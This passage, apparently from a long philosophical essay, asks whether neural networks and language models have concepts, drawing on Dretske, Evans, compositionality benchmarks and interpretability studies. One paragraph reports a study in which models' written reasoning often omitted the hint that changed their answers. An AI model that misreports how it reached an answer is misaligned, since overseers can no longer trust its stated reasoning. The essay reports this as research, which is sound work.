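By 2025 the evidence had become more complicated. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues studied models that take both pictures and text, and could move the share of shape answers from 49 to 72 per cent just by changing the prompt. Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the original result. They removed one kind of information at a time, rather than setting shape against texture, and measured how much worse the networks did. They concluded that the older networks had relied mainly on small-scale shapes rather than on texture, and that newer designs depended on those shapes much less. The researchers had faced a version of Stich's problem, because the earlier pictures did not fully separate the possible explanations of what the networks were responding to.

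Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013. In a famous example from the following year, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the patterns responsible for such errors can be useful, so the network may still have learned something about pandas. They altered small pictures so that a network would misclassify them, for instance by taking a dog for a cat. They then labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network entirely on pictures like this. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered pictures correctly 63 per cent of the time, where guessing among the ten categories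 would have given 10 per cent. The alterations contained patterns that are also associated with cats in ordinary pictures, though people don't notice them.

Defences have improved slowly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified 74 per cent of small, adversarially altered pictures, a record at the time. People got only about 90 per cent right, partly because some of the alterations had changed what the picture seemed to show. Javier Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had made little progress in a decade on even this simple form of the problem, and that attacks on large language models, which people now worry about, are harder to define and measure.

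### Mistaken, or right about something else?

Whether the small network misrepresents the aeroplane depends on the theory. If Fodor's argument against the 1981 theory is right, the theory implies that the network does not misrepresent it. An aeroplane would have had the same effect during training, so the network's answer means something like "bird or aeroplane in the sky", which is true. Fodor's own theory doesn't clearly count the answer as an error either, since neither the network's response to sky nor its response to birds depends on the other.

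Dretske's 1988 theory leaves it unclear what S represents, as it does with the rat. But the case is better for saying that the network's final answer has the function of indicating birds. The labels depended on whether there was a bird in the picture. If the labellers had seen an empty sky, they would have labelled it "not a bird", and they would have labelled a bird on grass "bird". Sky mattered only because it happened to appear in the pictures with birds. On this view, the network misrepresents the aeroplane.

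This raises the worry about the labellers' thoughts again, but the objection may not be decisive, since a machine without thoughts could also have produced labels that depended on birds. The same reasoning suggests that the network that classifies a cat as an elephant because of its skin is mistaken, as is the one that classifies the altered panda as a gibbon.

On Buckner's theory, a network with fixed weights cannot correct itself, so we shouldn't credit it with content as ambitious as "bird". When it labels an aeroplane "bird", it may be responding correctly to something that looks like the birds in its training set. If it could go on predicting its own input and learning from its errors, its states might come to track birds more closely, and calling the aeroplane a bird would then be a mistake. For Ramsey, the network has probably not represented anything, correctly or incorrectly, and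 the only person mistaken is whoever believes its answer.

Adding pictures of birds on grass and pictures of empty skies to the training set would help, because training would then strengthen B's connection and weaken S's. It would not remove every alternative, because a training set is finite and there will always be some other property that all of its birds share and none of its other pictures have. But a teacher also shows a child only a finite number of birds, so anyone who concludes for this reason that the network has no concept of a bird has to explain why the child has one.

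## What else does having a concept require?

A child who has the concept BIRD can do more with it than say "bird" at the right moments. She can wonder whether birds sleep, or notice that the garden has fewer of them than last year. The small network that sorts photographs can only raise or lower its one estimate of whether a photograph shows a bird.

A state can have the function of indicating something even if it can be used in only one way. Suppose a thermostat contains a network that learns when to switch on the boiler from how the residents correct it. On Dretske's theory, one of its internal states could acquire the function of indicating that the house is getting cold. But that state can only switch on the boiler. The thermostat can't use it to think that Norway is cold, or that yesterday was colder than today. Many philosophers therefore think that having a concept requires more than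 having a learned indicator, though they disagree about what else it requires.

### The Generality Constraint

In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the best-known further condition, the Generality Constraint, which requires that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. In an example from Grzankowski's *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (2022), someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall.

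Now imagine an animal that has learned to hide when it detects a hawk overhead and to peck when it detects a beetle on the ground. It has one detector for each situation and no others, so it can represent only two of the four situations in this table:

| | Overhead | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | yes | no |
| Beetle | no | yes |

Someone with the concepts HAWK, BEETLE, OVERHEAD and ON THE GROUND could think all four thoughts. The animal can't, because no part of either detector stands for hawks in general or for being overhead. The philosopher Martin Davies gives a similar example of a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but not a beetle diving on a hawk.

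Giving the animal two more detectors would fill the table but not give it the concepts. Evans saw a thought as the joint exercise of several abilities, so a person uses the same ability to think of a hawk whether she thinks of it as overhead or on the ground, whereas four separate detectors share no abilities.

A separate state for each word is not enough either. Suppose a network has four outputs, for "cat", "bird", "asleep" and "awake", and is shown a picture of a sleeping cat beside a bird that is awake. All four outputs come on, as they would for a sleeping bird beside a cat that is awake, so they list what is in the picture without representing which animal is asleep.

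Evans contrasted thought with the processes the brain uses to locate a sound. These processes represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but nobody expects them to be able to represent the speed of light. Perception may be limited in a similar way. Grzankowski can see that two neighbouring colour patches match, and he can see a third patch further away, but he can't see whether it matches the first, because he can't look directly at both at once.

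Evans concluded that thoughts and perceptions have different kinds of content. Grzankowski accepts Evans's constraint but rejects this conclusion. He argues that if a thinker can think of a, think of F and combine the two, these abilities already explain why her thoughts are general, without a special kind of content.

The constraint describes what thinkers can do when nothing interferes. A blow to the head might stop someone from forming a particular thought without depriving her of the concepts in it. Evans also exempted combinations that make no sense, though Grzankowski sees no reason why a person couldn't think that Churchill is a prime number.

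### What pigeons can compare

Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues that some animal mental states fail the constraint and therefore have nonconceptual content. His argument, which he published in full in 2012, relies on pigeons' ability to compare quantities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Animal Cognition*). Pigeons seem to represent amounts with analog magnitudes, which are internal quantities that grow with the amount they represent, as a column of mercury rises with the temperature. How well a pigeon can tell two amounts apart depends on their ratio.

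Suppose that a pigeon can tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the smaller is at most nine-tenths of the larger. The table shows when the pigeon can represent the number on the left as smaller than the number at the top.

| | 38 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| 38 | – | no | yes |

The pigeon can represent 38 as fewer than 50 and 30 as fewer than 40. By the Generality Constraint, it should then be able to represent 38 as fewer than 40, but it can't. Beck concludes that nonconceptual content occurs in thinking as well as in perception, and that whether a state has such content is largely an empirical matter that depends on the structure of the underlying neural representations.

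Beck's argument poses a problem for Dretske's theory. A pigeon can learn to choose one key after many pecks and another after few. Dretske's theory implies that the pigeon has then acquired simple concepts of amounts, while Beck's argument implies that it has not.

A person can think something without being able to tell whether it is true. She can wonder whether the left of two jars holds more sweets even if she can't see which does, but she has words for "left", "jar" and "more". If the pigeon has only the magnitudes, and two of them are too close to affect it differently, it is hard to say what thinking that one is smaller would consist in.

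Gray (2014) replies in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* that pigeons may have vaguer concepts than ours. They probably have no concept of 38, but they might have a concept of "38ish", which covers a spread of amounts. On this account, 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish, so a pigeon that fails to treat 38 pecks as fewer than 40 is not failing to think a true thought. The difficulty is that "not less than" behaves strangely for such concepts. The pigeon can't tell 38 from 40, 40 from 42, and so on up to 50, yet it can tell 38 from 50. But many ordinary concepts are like this, such as baldness, where removing one hair never seems to make a man bald but removing all of them does.

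Other philosophers relax the constraint. Elisabeth Camp and Peter Carruthers hold that conceptual abilities come in degrees, so an animal may be able to recombine some of its representations but not others. Carruthers (2009) argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the claim that invertebrates have genuine concepts. If these philosophers are right, we should ask how many and what kinds of combinations a network can form, instead of whether it passes a single test.

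### Thinking about what is absent

Camp thinks recombination is not enough for fully conceptual thought, which must also be independent of present stimuli. She calls animals that depend on their surroundings to prompt each thought "passive reactors". Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, draws finer distinctions among the cases between a passive reactor and a human thinker.

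An animal that can represent wolves and the river may be more or less independent in how it uses those representations. At the lowest level, it can represent a wolf at the river only when it perceives one there. At the next level, a fresh track can also make it represent that a wolf was there earlier. A more independent animal can think of the wolf at the river whatever it is perceiving, but only if it has learned or inherited that information. The most independent animal can combine the concepts in ways nothing has taught it, and think of a wolf crossing the river in a boat.

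Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, denies that any such ability is necessary. He imagines a creature that uses a representation to identify things it perceives but has too little working memory to keep it active once they are gone. If a surgically implanted chip gave the creature more memory, it could use the same representation to think about absent things. It would be odd to say that the chip had supplied the concept, since it only added memory. Quilty-Dunn concludes that having a concept is just storing a certain symbol, even one that its owner can never retrieve.

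His view separates having a concept from using it, but it doesn't explain what makes the stored symbol stand for dogs rather than wolves. Dretske answers that the symbol had an effect during learning because of what it indicated. On his theory, someone could perhaps keep a learned concept after losing all use of it, but could not have learned it without using it.

A network that sorts photographs is at Danón's lowest level, since it represents birds only when it receives a picture. A language model can write about wolves without a wolf, track or picture to respond to. It can also explain why a wolf would be bad at rowing, although the question doesn't indicate that a wolf is in a boat. A model does nothing until it receives text, though, and in that respect it is a passive reactor. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so a model that reasons for many pages before answering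 is responding mostly to its own writing. People's trains of thought also often start with somebody else's question.

### Inference and reasons

Tyler Burge ties concepts to logical inference. In "that table is brown", we use "table" to help pick out a thing and "brown" to say something about it. Burge thinks that perception only picks things out as being of some kind, and that a representation is conceptual only if it can also be used to say something about a thing, as in the premises and conclusions of arguments. Robert Brandom goes further and holds that a concept's content consists in its role in giving and asking for reasons. On his view, a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red doesn't have the concept, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they are not green.

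Language models draw many inferences of this kind, but their inferences have had surprising gaps. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the celebrities, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't identify her son when given her name. The gap concerned what the model had stored in training, because models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt. So the model had the pieces of the reversed fact and could make the inference, but training on the original fact had not taught it the reverse.

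John McDowell requires more than drawing the right conclusions. He holds that conceptual thought must be answerable to reasons, so that a thinker can ask whether she ought to believe what she is inclined to believe. A chatbot will defend its answers and often change them when a user points out a mistake, but it is hard to know whether the reasons it gives have anything to do with how it reached the answer.

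In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, then explained their choice by its quality. A thinker who sometimes invents her reasons may still be answerable to reasons in general, so the results count against a model only if its stated reasons rarely guide it.

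### Concepts as an interface

In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), Nicholas Shea argues that concepts connect general-purpose reasoning, which can combine any concept with any other, to special-purpose systems, such as those for seeing, moving, feeling and evaluating. Suppose you ask someone whether a cow would fit in a lift. She probably hasn't stored the answer, but she can combine COW with LIFT and then use her visual system to imagine the cow inside. In *Concepts as Plug & Play Devices* (2022), Shea complains that research has concentrated on how people categorise things in front of them and neglected cases like this one, which begin with a thought.

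Sarah Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, argues that language models fail this "plug-and-playability" test for concepts because they process only the form of language and lack the experiential systems that human concepts connect with. She leaves open whether the models share our ability to reason in the abstract.

Shea draws a more cautious conclusion in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in several ways. A demanding definition would require everything he describes in people, including working memory, control over attention and what he calls a global playground, where special-purpose representations fit together into one picture of a situation. A less demanding definition would require only the capacity for general-purpose combination. Young children, some animals and some computer systems might then have concepts, but these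 would not give them the same power to work things out.

He also doubts that it is obvious which systems a model lacks. If a language model has learned how similar the colours are to one another, that may give it a way to run simple simulations of colour. Even so, he thinks current chatbots do not think in the hybrid way that people do. He thinks this hybrid thinking helps people with the frame problem, which is the problem of finding what is relevant to a question among everything they know.

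### Do networks have the right causal structure?

Evans's constraint concerns the abilities behind a thinker's performance, so a network might produce all the right answers and still fail it. Davies argued that networks do fail it, or at least that the kind of network he knew did. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, his paper of 1991, finds a tension between neural networks, which philosophers call connectionist systems, and our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers who have concepts and draw inferences. Together with a paper of his from 1990, it suggests this argument:

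1. A person who thinks that a certain animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers, whichever animal it is.
2. If she makes all these inferences because she has the concept BIRD, they must have a common cause inside her.
3. A single mechanism can produce them all only if the thoughts share some physical property that it responds to, as the written sentences share the word "bird".
4. In a network, the pattern of activation for a thing changes with the context, so the states that concern birds share no such property.
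5. So a network's inferences about birds have no common cause of the right kind, and it does not have the concept.

A brain is also a network of simple units. If it works as Davies supposed artificial networks do, then by the same argument people have no concepts either. Davies took this possibility seriously, but others may see it as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, answers the 1990 version, which concerns tacit knowledge of rules. A system tacitly knows a rule when it contains no written statement of the rule but does more than merely conform to it. For example, a network might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" with "Paris" because it has memorised each prompt separately, or because one process produces both answers. The network tacitly knows where the tower is only in the second case.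 Researchers can tell the two cases apart by altering the network, because changing a shared process changes every answer that depends on it, while changing one memorised link changes only one answer.

Davies thought a network could not have the shared process because its inputs had no shared property. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee", for instance, would differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that requiring a shared property is too strict. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity is enough to send related prompts through the same process.

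Her evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered weights in the language model GPT-J so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left other facts alone. In one case, after a change that placed the tower in Berlin, the model generated text saying that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls this evidence preliminary because the changes did not always carry over and later researchers found that altering other parts of the network worked about as well.

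Budding may have conceded more than she needed to. In a standard language model, the first layer gives "coffee" the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, apart from information about its position, and context changes the list only in later layers. So sentences that contain the same word share a property of the kind Davies wanted. Sentences that refer to the same thing in different words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tall iron tower in Paris", don't share this property, so Budding's weaker condition is still needed for them.

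Even if Budding is right, tacit knowledge need not involve concepts, and she doesn't address whether it does. English speakers tacitly know rules of grammar that they lack the concepts to state. Evans distinguished such knowledge from belief by how narrowly it is used. A person uses her tacit knowledge of grammar only to speak and understand, whereas she can use a belief in any project she has. The model's remark about the Brandenburg Gate is interesting because nobody had altered what the model said about walking routes, so the altered fact seems to have been available for more than one purpose.

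### Is a conceptual role enough?

If Piantadosi and Hill are right that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, a state must take part in the right inferences and combinations to mean "bird", so reasoning is not a further requirement.

They support the view with concepts that no set of examples could fix. People understand "postage stamp", yet a country could make its stamps of clear glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. What these have in common is roughly that somebody pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because a new way of paying had changed the concept PAYMENT and the concept of a stamp changed with it. People can also think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although no such thing exists. In physics, "force" gets much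 of its meaning from the equation

f = ma

which relates force to mass and acceleration without defining any of the three.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a model that predicts text may likewise recover some of the relations between concepts that produced the text. They claim only that language models capture some aspects of meaning, and they treat reference to things in the world as a further aspect that matters for some concepts but not others. A model that has never seen a coconut would then be like people before chemistry, who had a concept of water without knowing that it is H₂O.

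Conceptual role is most plausible as an account of meaning for logical words such as "and", which refer to nothing and seem to get their meaning from a few rules of inference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" means nothing when a language model produces it.

A narrower doubt is about which relations between concepts matter. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that theories of conceptual role have traditionally required sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence shows only that models place words close together when people judge them similar. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and may be close together in a model, but anyone who has the two concepts knows that what is hot is not cold. Piantadosi and Hill also cite models' success at reasoning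 problems, which is better evidence for their purpose. Researchers were divided when Piantadosi and Hill wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Combining familiar parts in new ways

Evans's constraint suggests a simple experiment. Researchers can leave some combinations out of a network's training and then see whether it can handle them.

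Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this in 2018 with about 20,000 commands in a tiny artificial language. A network had to turn each command into actions, for example "walk twice" into WALK WALK. When they trained it on a random 80 per cent of the commands, it got 99.8 per cent of the others right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every kind of command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk left". The best network got only 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right, such as "jump twice". A person who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean has no trouble with "jump twice". In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found a milder version of the same weakness with English sentences. Their networks interpreted 96 to 99 per cent of familiar kinds of sentence correctly, but only 16 to 35 per cent when, for example, a noun that had appeared in training only as a subject became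 an object.

Tristan Thrush and colleagues (2022) tested models that match pictures with captions. Each of their 400 items had two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People matched both pairs correctly in about 86 per cent of items. No model did better than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing. The models were rather like the network that detects a cat, a bird, sleep and wakefulness, but not which animal is asleep.

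These failures turned out to depend on training. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, so that it practised working out new words from a few examples and combining them. They compared it with 25 people on a language of nonsense words that was new to both. The people gave the correct answer 81 per cent of the time and the network 82 per cent. The network also did almost perfectly on the "jump" test, but it still failed when the answers had to be longer than any in its training. So a network can learn to recombine words without special machinery for symbols. Children also get a great deal of practice, which weakens a possible objection that the training merely turned recombination into a familiar task.

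By 2025, researchers were finding that networks could combine parts in new ways without such special practice. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug showed that ordinary networks learned to handle unseen combinations as they were made larger and given more data, so long as the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. Yinglun Zhu and colleagues argued that the usual way of scoring the picture-and-caption test had hidden much of what models could do. When they scored each item by the best overall pairing of pictures with captions, and used these pairings to improve the results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beat the estimated human score. Their method makes the task easier, though, because requiring each caption to match exactly one picture leaves only two possible pairings.

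Progress was fastest on puzzles that require several rules at once. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of such puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to make the same change to a new grid. The change may depend, for instance, on both the shape and the colour of the objects. People solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles on average, and the leading models solved less than 5 per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved about 85 per cent.

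A high score doesn't show which concepts a model used to get it. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave models simpler puzzles of the same kind, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked them to state the rule they had used. OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people when it received the grids as text. But its rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did, and more often relied on incidental features of the grids that happened to give the right answer. When it received the grids as pictures, it was much less accurate, though it often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the model's grasp of the concepts with text and underestimate it with pictures.

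*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* argues that the successes and failures of current models form a pattern unlike that of any naturally intelligent system. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) holds that neural networks are not in principle at odds with systematic thought, and that recombination is no longer the hard part. It argues that networks still don't meet a harder demand, which is to bring their thoughts together into a consistent and well-organised whole. GPT-4's trouble with celebrities and their parents is a small example of this failure.

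A philosopher who thinks that concept possession comes in degrees can accept uneven performance as evidence of partial possession. Someone who holds the strict constraint has to decide which failures count against possession. When a tired person muddles a sentence, we say that she has the concepts but tiredness interfered, because we have some idea of how it affects people. Nobody has a comparable account of what interferes with a language model, so it is often unclear whether a wrong answer shows that the model lacks a concept or only failed to use it.

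## What do studies of networks' internal states show?

Researchers can record and change any activation inside a network, so they can study more than its answers. They have found units that respond to faces or to a certain number of dots, and patterns that respond to the same idea in several languages. People often describe such discoveries as finding a network's concepts. That description can refer to three different findings, each of which needs its own method.

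| Finding | Method |
|---|---|
| Correlation: a state tends to occur when something of a certain category is present | Read the category off the activations |
| Use: the state makes a difference to what the network does | Change the activations and watch the output |
| Function: training gave the state that use because of what it indicates | Compare the network before and after training, or after different kinds of training |

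Suppose a network for sorting birds from non-birds has a unit that responds to rain. If the weight between this unit and the output is zero, the unit correlates with rain but the network doesn't use it. In a network that got its weights by chance rather than training, a unit that responds to birds might be strongly connected to the output "bird". The network would use the unit, but the unit would have no learned function.

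*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and adds a distinction between information a system could use and information it does use. The signals leaving a person's eye carry information about which object she is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before that information is easy to extract. Researchers often count information as easy to extract if a linear decoder can recover it. A linear decoder is a small program that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the decoder, so its success shows that the information is available to the decoder, not that the network uses it.

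### What researchers call a concept

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, note that researchers now commonly understand the concepts in a language model as parts of its activation space. In the simplest case, a concept is a direction in that space. A model with only two units might give "a person is happy" activations of 4 and 3, and "a person is sad" 1 and 3. It might give "a dog is happy" 5 and 1, and "a dog is sad" 2 and 1. For both the person and the dog, going from sad to happy raises the first activation by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Researchers would call this direction the model's concept of happiness. Real models have thousands of units in each layer, and the differences between such pairs of sentences match only roughly.

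Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by combining a few items from a long list of directions, called features.

Researchers also use the word "concept" for things that nobody would call a constituent of thought. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) counts even the language of a text as a concept. A model writing in French needs some state that keeps it writing in French, but it need not be thinking about French, just as someone with a Scottish accent need not be thinking about Scotland. When researchers report that a model has a concept, they may therefore mean only that they have found a direction that correlates with something, or one that changes the output.

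### Concepts from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether language models can work out which thing a definition describes. For "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the right answer is "moon". They mainly studied LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict text, using definitions of 1,854 everyday objects. Each prompt began with examples of other definitions and their correct words. The model gave exactly the right word about 80 per cent of the time with one example and about 89 per cent with 24.

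To check whether the model was just copying, the researchers sometimes put the test definition among the examples with a false label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As the researchers added correct examples about other objects, the model gave the right word more often.

Xu and colleagues then recorded the activations in the model's second-to-last layer just before it answered. They measured how similar the activations were for every pair of objects, and repeated this with different examples in the prompt. The similarities after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with those after 120. The similarities between objects therefore hardly depended on what came before them in the prompt, which is some evidence that the model has the recurring states that the representation view of concepts requires.

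This arrangement also resembled people's. When people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out, the model's similarities predicted 52 per cent of their choices. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and because people disagree with one another, the highest score possible was about 68 per cent. The model did worst when people relied on colour or texture. Its activations could be used to sort 91 per cent of 962 objects correctly into 23 categories, compared with 78 per cent for an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. They also predicted people's ratings on 48 of 52 scales, such as how fast various animals are, with correlations above 0.5.

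Finally, Xu and colleagues used brain scans of three people who had looked at 8,740 photographs of 720 objects. The model's activations for an object's definition helped predict activity across much of the visual cortex when a person saw that object. But in the earliest visual areas, numbers derived from human similarity judgements contained information that the model's activations lacked.

All this is good evidence of correlation. The model very likely uses something in the layer Xu and colleagues studied, since it computes its answer directly from that layer. But they did not change the activations to test whether the similarities that match people's judgements contribute to the answers, and they acknowledge that models may not draw on these states when writing ordinary text. They found that models whose arrangement of objects resembled LLaMA3-70B's did better on other tests of language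 and reasoning. But larger models trained on more text also tended to have a more similar arrangement, so size and training might explain both the similarity and the better results.

Landau and Keren describe work from 2026 by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models are more likely to match by accident. When they corrected for this, many previously reported similarities between models disappeared, though some more local ones remained. Gröger and colleagues did not apply the correction to Xu and colleagues' figures. Landau and Keren add that even a real similarity between two models would not settle what either model's states represent.

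### Putting a mill in place of a skirt

To show that a model uses a state, researchers have to change it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same features for smallness and oppositeness. If such states are shared between languages, it should be possible to take one from a prompt in one language and use it in a prompt in another.

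Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, did this with single words:

1. They asked a model to translate "molino", the Spanish word for a mill, into English, and recorded its activations at the end of that word.
2. They did the same for other pairs of languages, such as Polish and Russian, and averaged the results.
3. They asked the model to translate the Estonian word for a skirt, "seelik", into French.
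4. At the end of "seelik", they replaced the model's activations with the average for a mill.
5. If the model then wrote "moulin", the French word for a mill, the average had carried the meaning without tying it to the languages it came from.

The study used 256 pairs of nouns and tested EuroLLM, a small model with versions saved throughout training. In most pairs of languages, the replacement produced the expected word at least as often as asking the model to translate that word. This was already true early in training, so the model did not seem to begin with separate concepts for each language and merge them later.

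Native speakers who checked the answers found that some of the apparent improvements were not better translations. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model first translated it as "avocado", which was wrong according to the answer key. After the replacement it wrote "attorney", because averaging over several languages had removed the French ambiguity. Many of the wrong answers were nearly right, such as a more general term or the name of a related thing.

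The experiment shows that the network uses these states, as well as showing a correlation, but only for nouns and only when translating one word at a time. A state that helps with translation could still be useless for working out whether a mill needs wind. Körner and colleagues also point out that the states might behave differently in reasoning or in longer writing.

The saved versions also provide some evidence about the effects of training. The last tenth of the training data contained translations between many languages, whereas earlier translations had mostly been to or from English. During this last stage, the replacements became better at producing the exact word rather than a synonym. This suggests that the new data tied the shared states more closely to words in each language, although other parts of the data changed at the same time. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs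 with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests the effects of training more directly by comparing several models trained on different proportions of English. Controlling the training in this way is the best means of finding out which parts of it gave a state its use.

### From sentences to pictures

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, asked whether a direction found in text could change the pictures that a model makes. They studied three models that use the same weights to produce words and images. To find a direction for happiness, they gave a model 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences in activation. They then added a multiple of this average, v, to the model's activations, h, while it generated a picture:

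h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. In the two-unit example, v is (3, 0), and adding it with α = 1 to the state for "a person is sad", (1, 3), gives the state for "a person is happy", (4, 3). Researchers call changing a state in this way steering. Zeng and colleagues also did the reverse, taking v from pairs of edited pictures and adding it while the model generated text.

They tried eight contrasts with 20 prompts each, and used another AI model to rate whether the output had changed as intended. Its ratings agreed moderately well with people's. In the middle layers of a model called UniAR, directions from text had on average 84 per cent as much effect on pictures as directions from pictures did. Directions from pictures had 74 per cent as much effect on text as directions from text did. A direction for formal language also made pictures show people in more formal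 clothes.

Directions for emotion transferred well both from text to pictures and from pictures to text. Directions for size transferred from text to pictures, but those from pictures had only about a third of the usual effect on text. Transfer failed in most settings for left versus right. UniAR may also have had an advantage, because it receives images in a form that earlier training had already aligned with language, while the other two models use a form designed for reconstructing pixels.

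Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, report that in models that place images and captions in a common space, such as CLIP, the image and caption features for the same concept do not share a direction. They looked for features separately in the images and in the captions, then matched the ones that tended to be active together. For baseball, the angle between the matched features was about 55 degrees, where 0 would mean the same direction and 90 would mean no overlap.

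The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When two directions are 55 degrees apart, moving one unit along the first also moves 0.57 units along the second, so adding the caption's direction would partly move the model's state in the image's direction too. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that steering transferred better between closer directions. But partial overlap makes it hard to say whether a model has one concept of baseball or two connected ones. If a concept is a recurring type of state, someone has to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same type, and these experiments don't settle that.

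Steering is also limited as evidence that a network uses a state, because it shows how the network responds when someone adds a direction, sometimes at strengths close to those that make the output break down. The network might rarely be in such a state without steering. A better test of whether it normally relies on a state is to remove that state during ordinary tasks and see what the network can no longer do.

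### Faces without experience

If training gives a network's states their functions, the states of a network with random weights have no functions, though some may still correlate with things. Researchers can therefore check a finding by applying the same method to a trained network and a random one. If the results are the same, they are not evidence of a learned function.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave random weights to AlexNet, a network designed to classify photographs, and showed it pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the layer they studied responded more strongly to faces than to anything else. These units did not respond this way to scrambled faces, so they were sensitive to the arrangement of the parts. They also responded to new sets of faces.

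Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 object categories and found selective units for only 39, mostly things with a simple and distinctive appearance. Random connections can apparently produce selective units for these because the pictures in each category already resemble one another.

Baek and colleagues removed the untrained network's final layers and trained a separate classifier to detect faces from the activations of its face units. The classifier did this well, but the network itself did not use the units. On Dretske's theory, the units indicated faces to some degree but, like tree rings, could not misrepresent anything.

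Baek and colleagues then trained the network on different sets of pictures. Training on pictures without recognisable faces made the face units less selective, while training on a set to which they had added many faces made them more selective. Training on the standard set, which includes some faces but has no category for them, also made the units less selective. This suggests that training makes face units more selective when distinguishing faces helps with the task, and that including faces in the pictures is not enough. We should expect this if training preserves states because of what they indicate.

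### Number before and after training

Studies of number have produced similar results. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet and found units that responded to particular numbers of dots. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that untrained networks also have units that respond most to an empty picture, but that the responses of number units varied more in untrained networks than in a trained one.

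Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, studied how units that respond to particular numbers change when a network learns about number. Their network had already learned to recognise objects, and it contained many of these units. But when they tested it on how many dots were in a picture, from one to nine, it was right only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The network had states that correlated with number but was not using them to answer. After training on number, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

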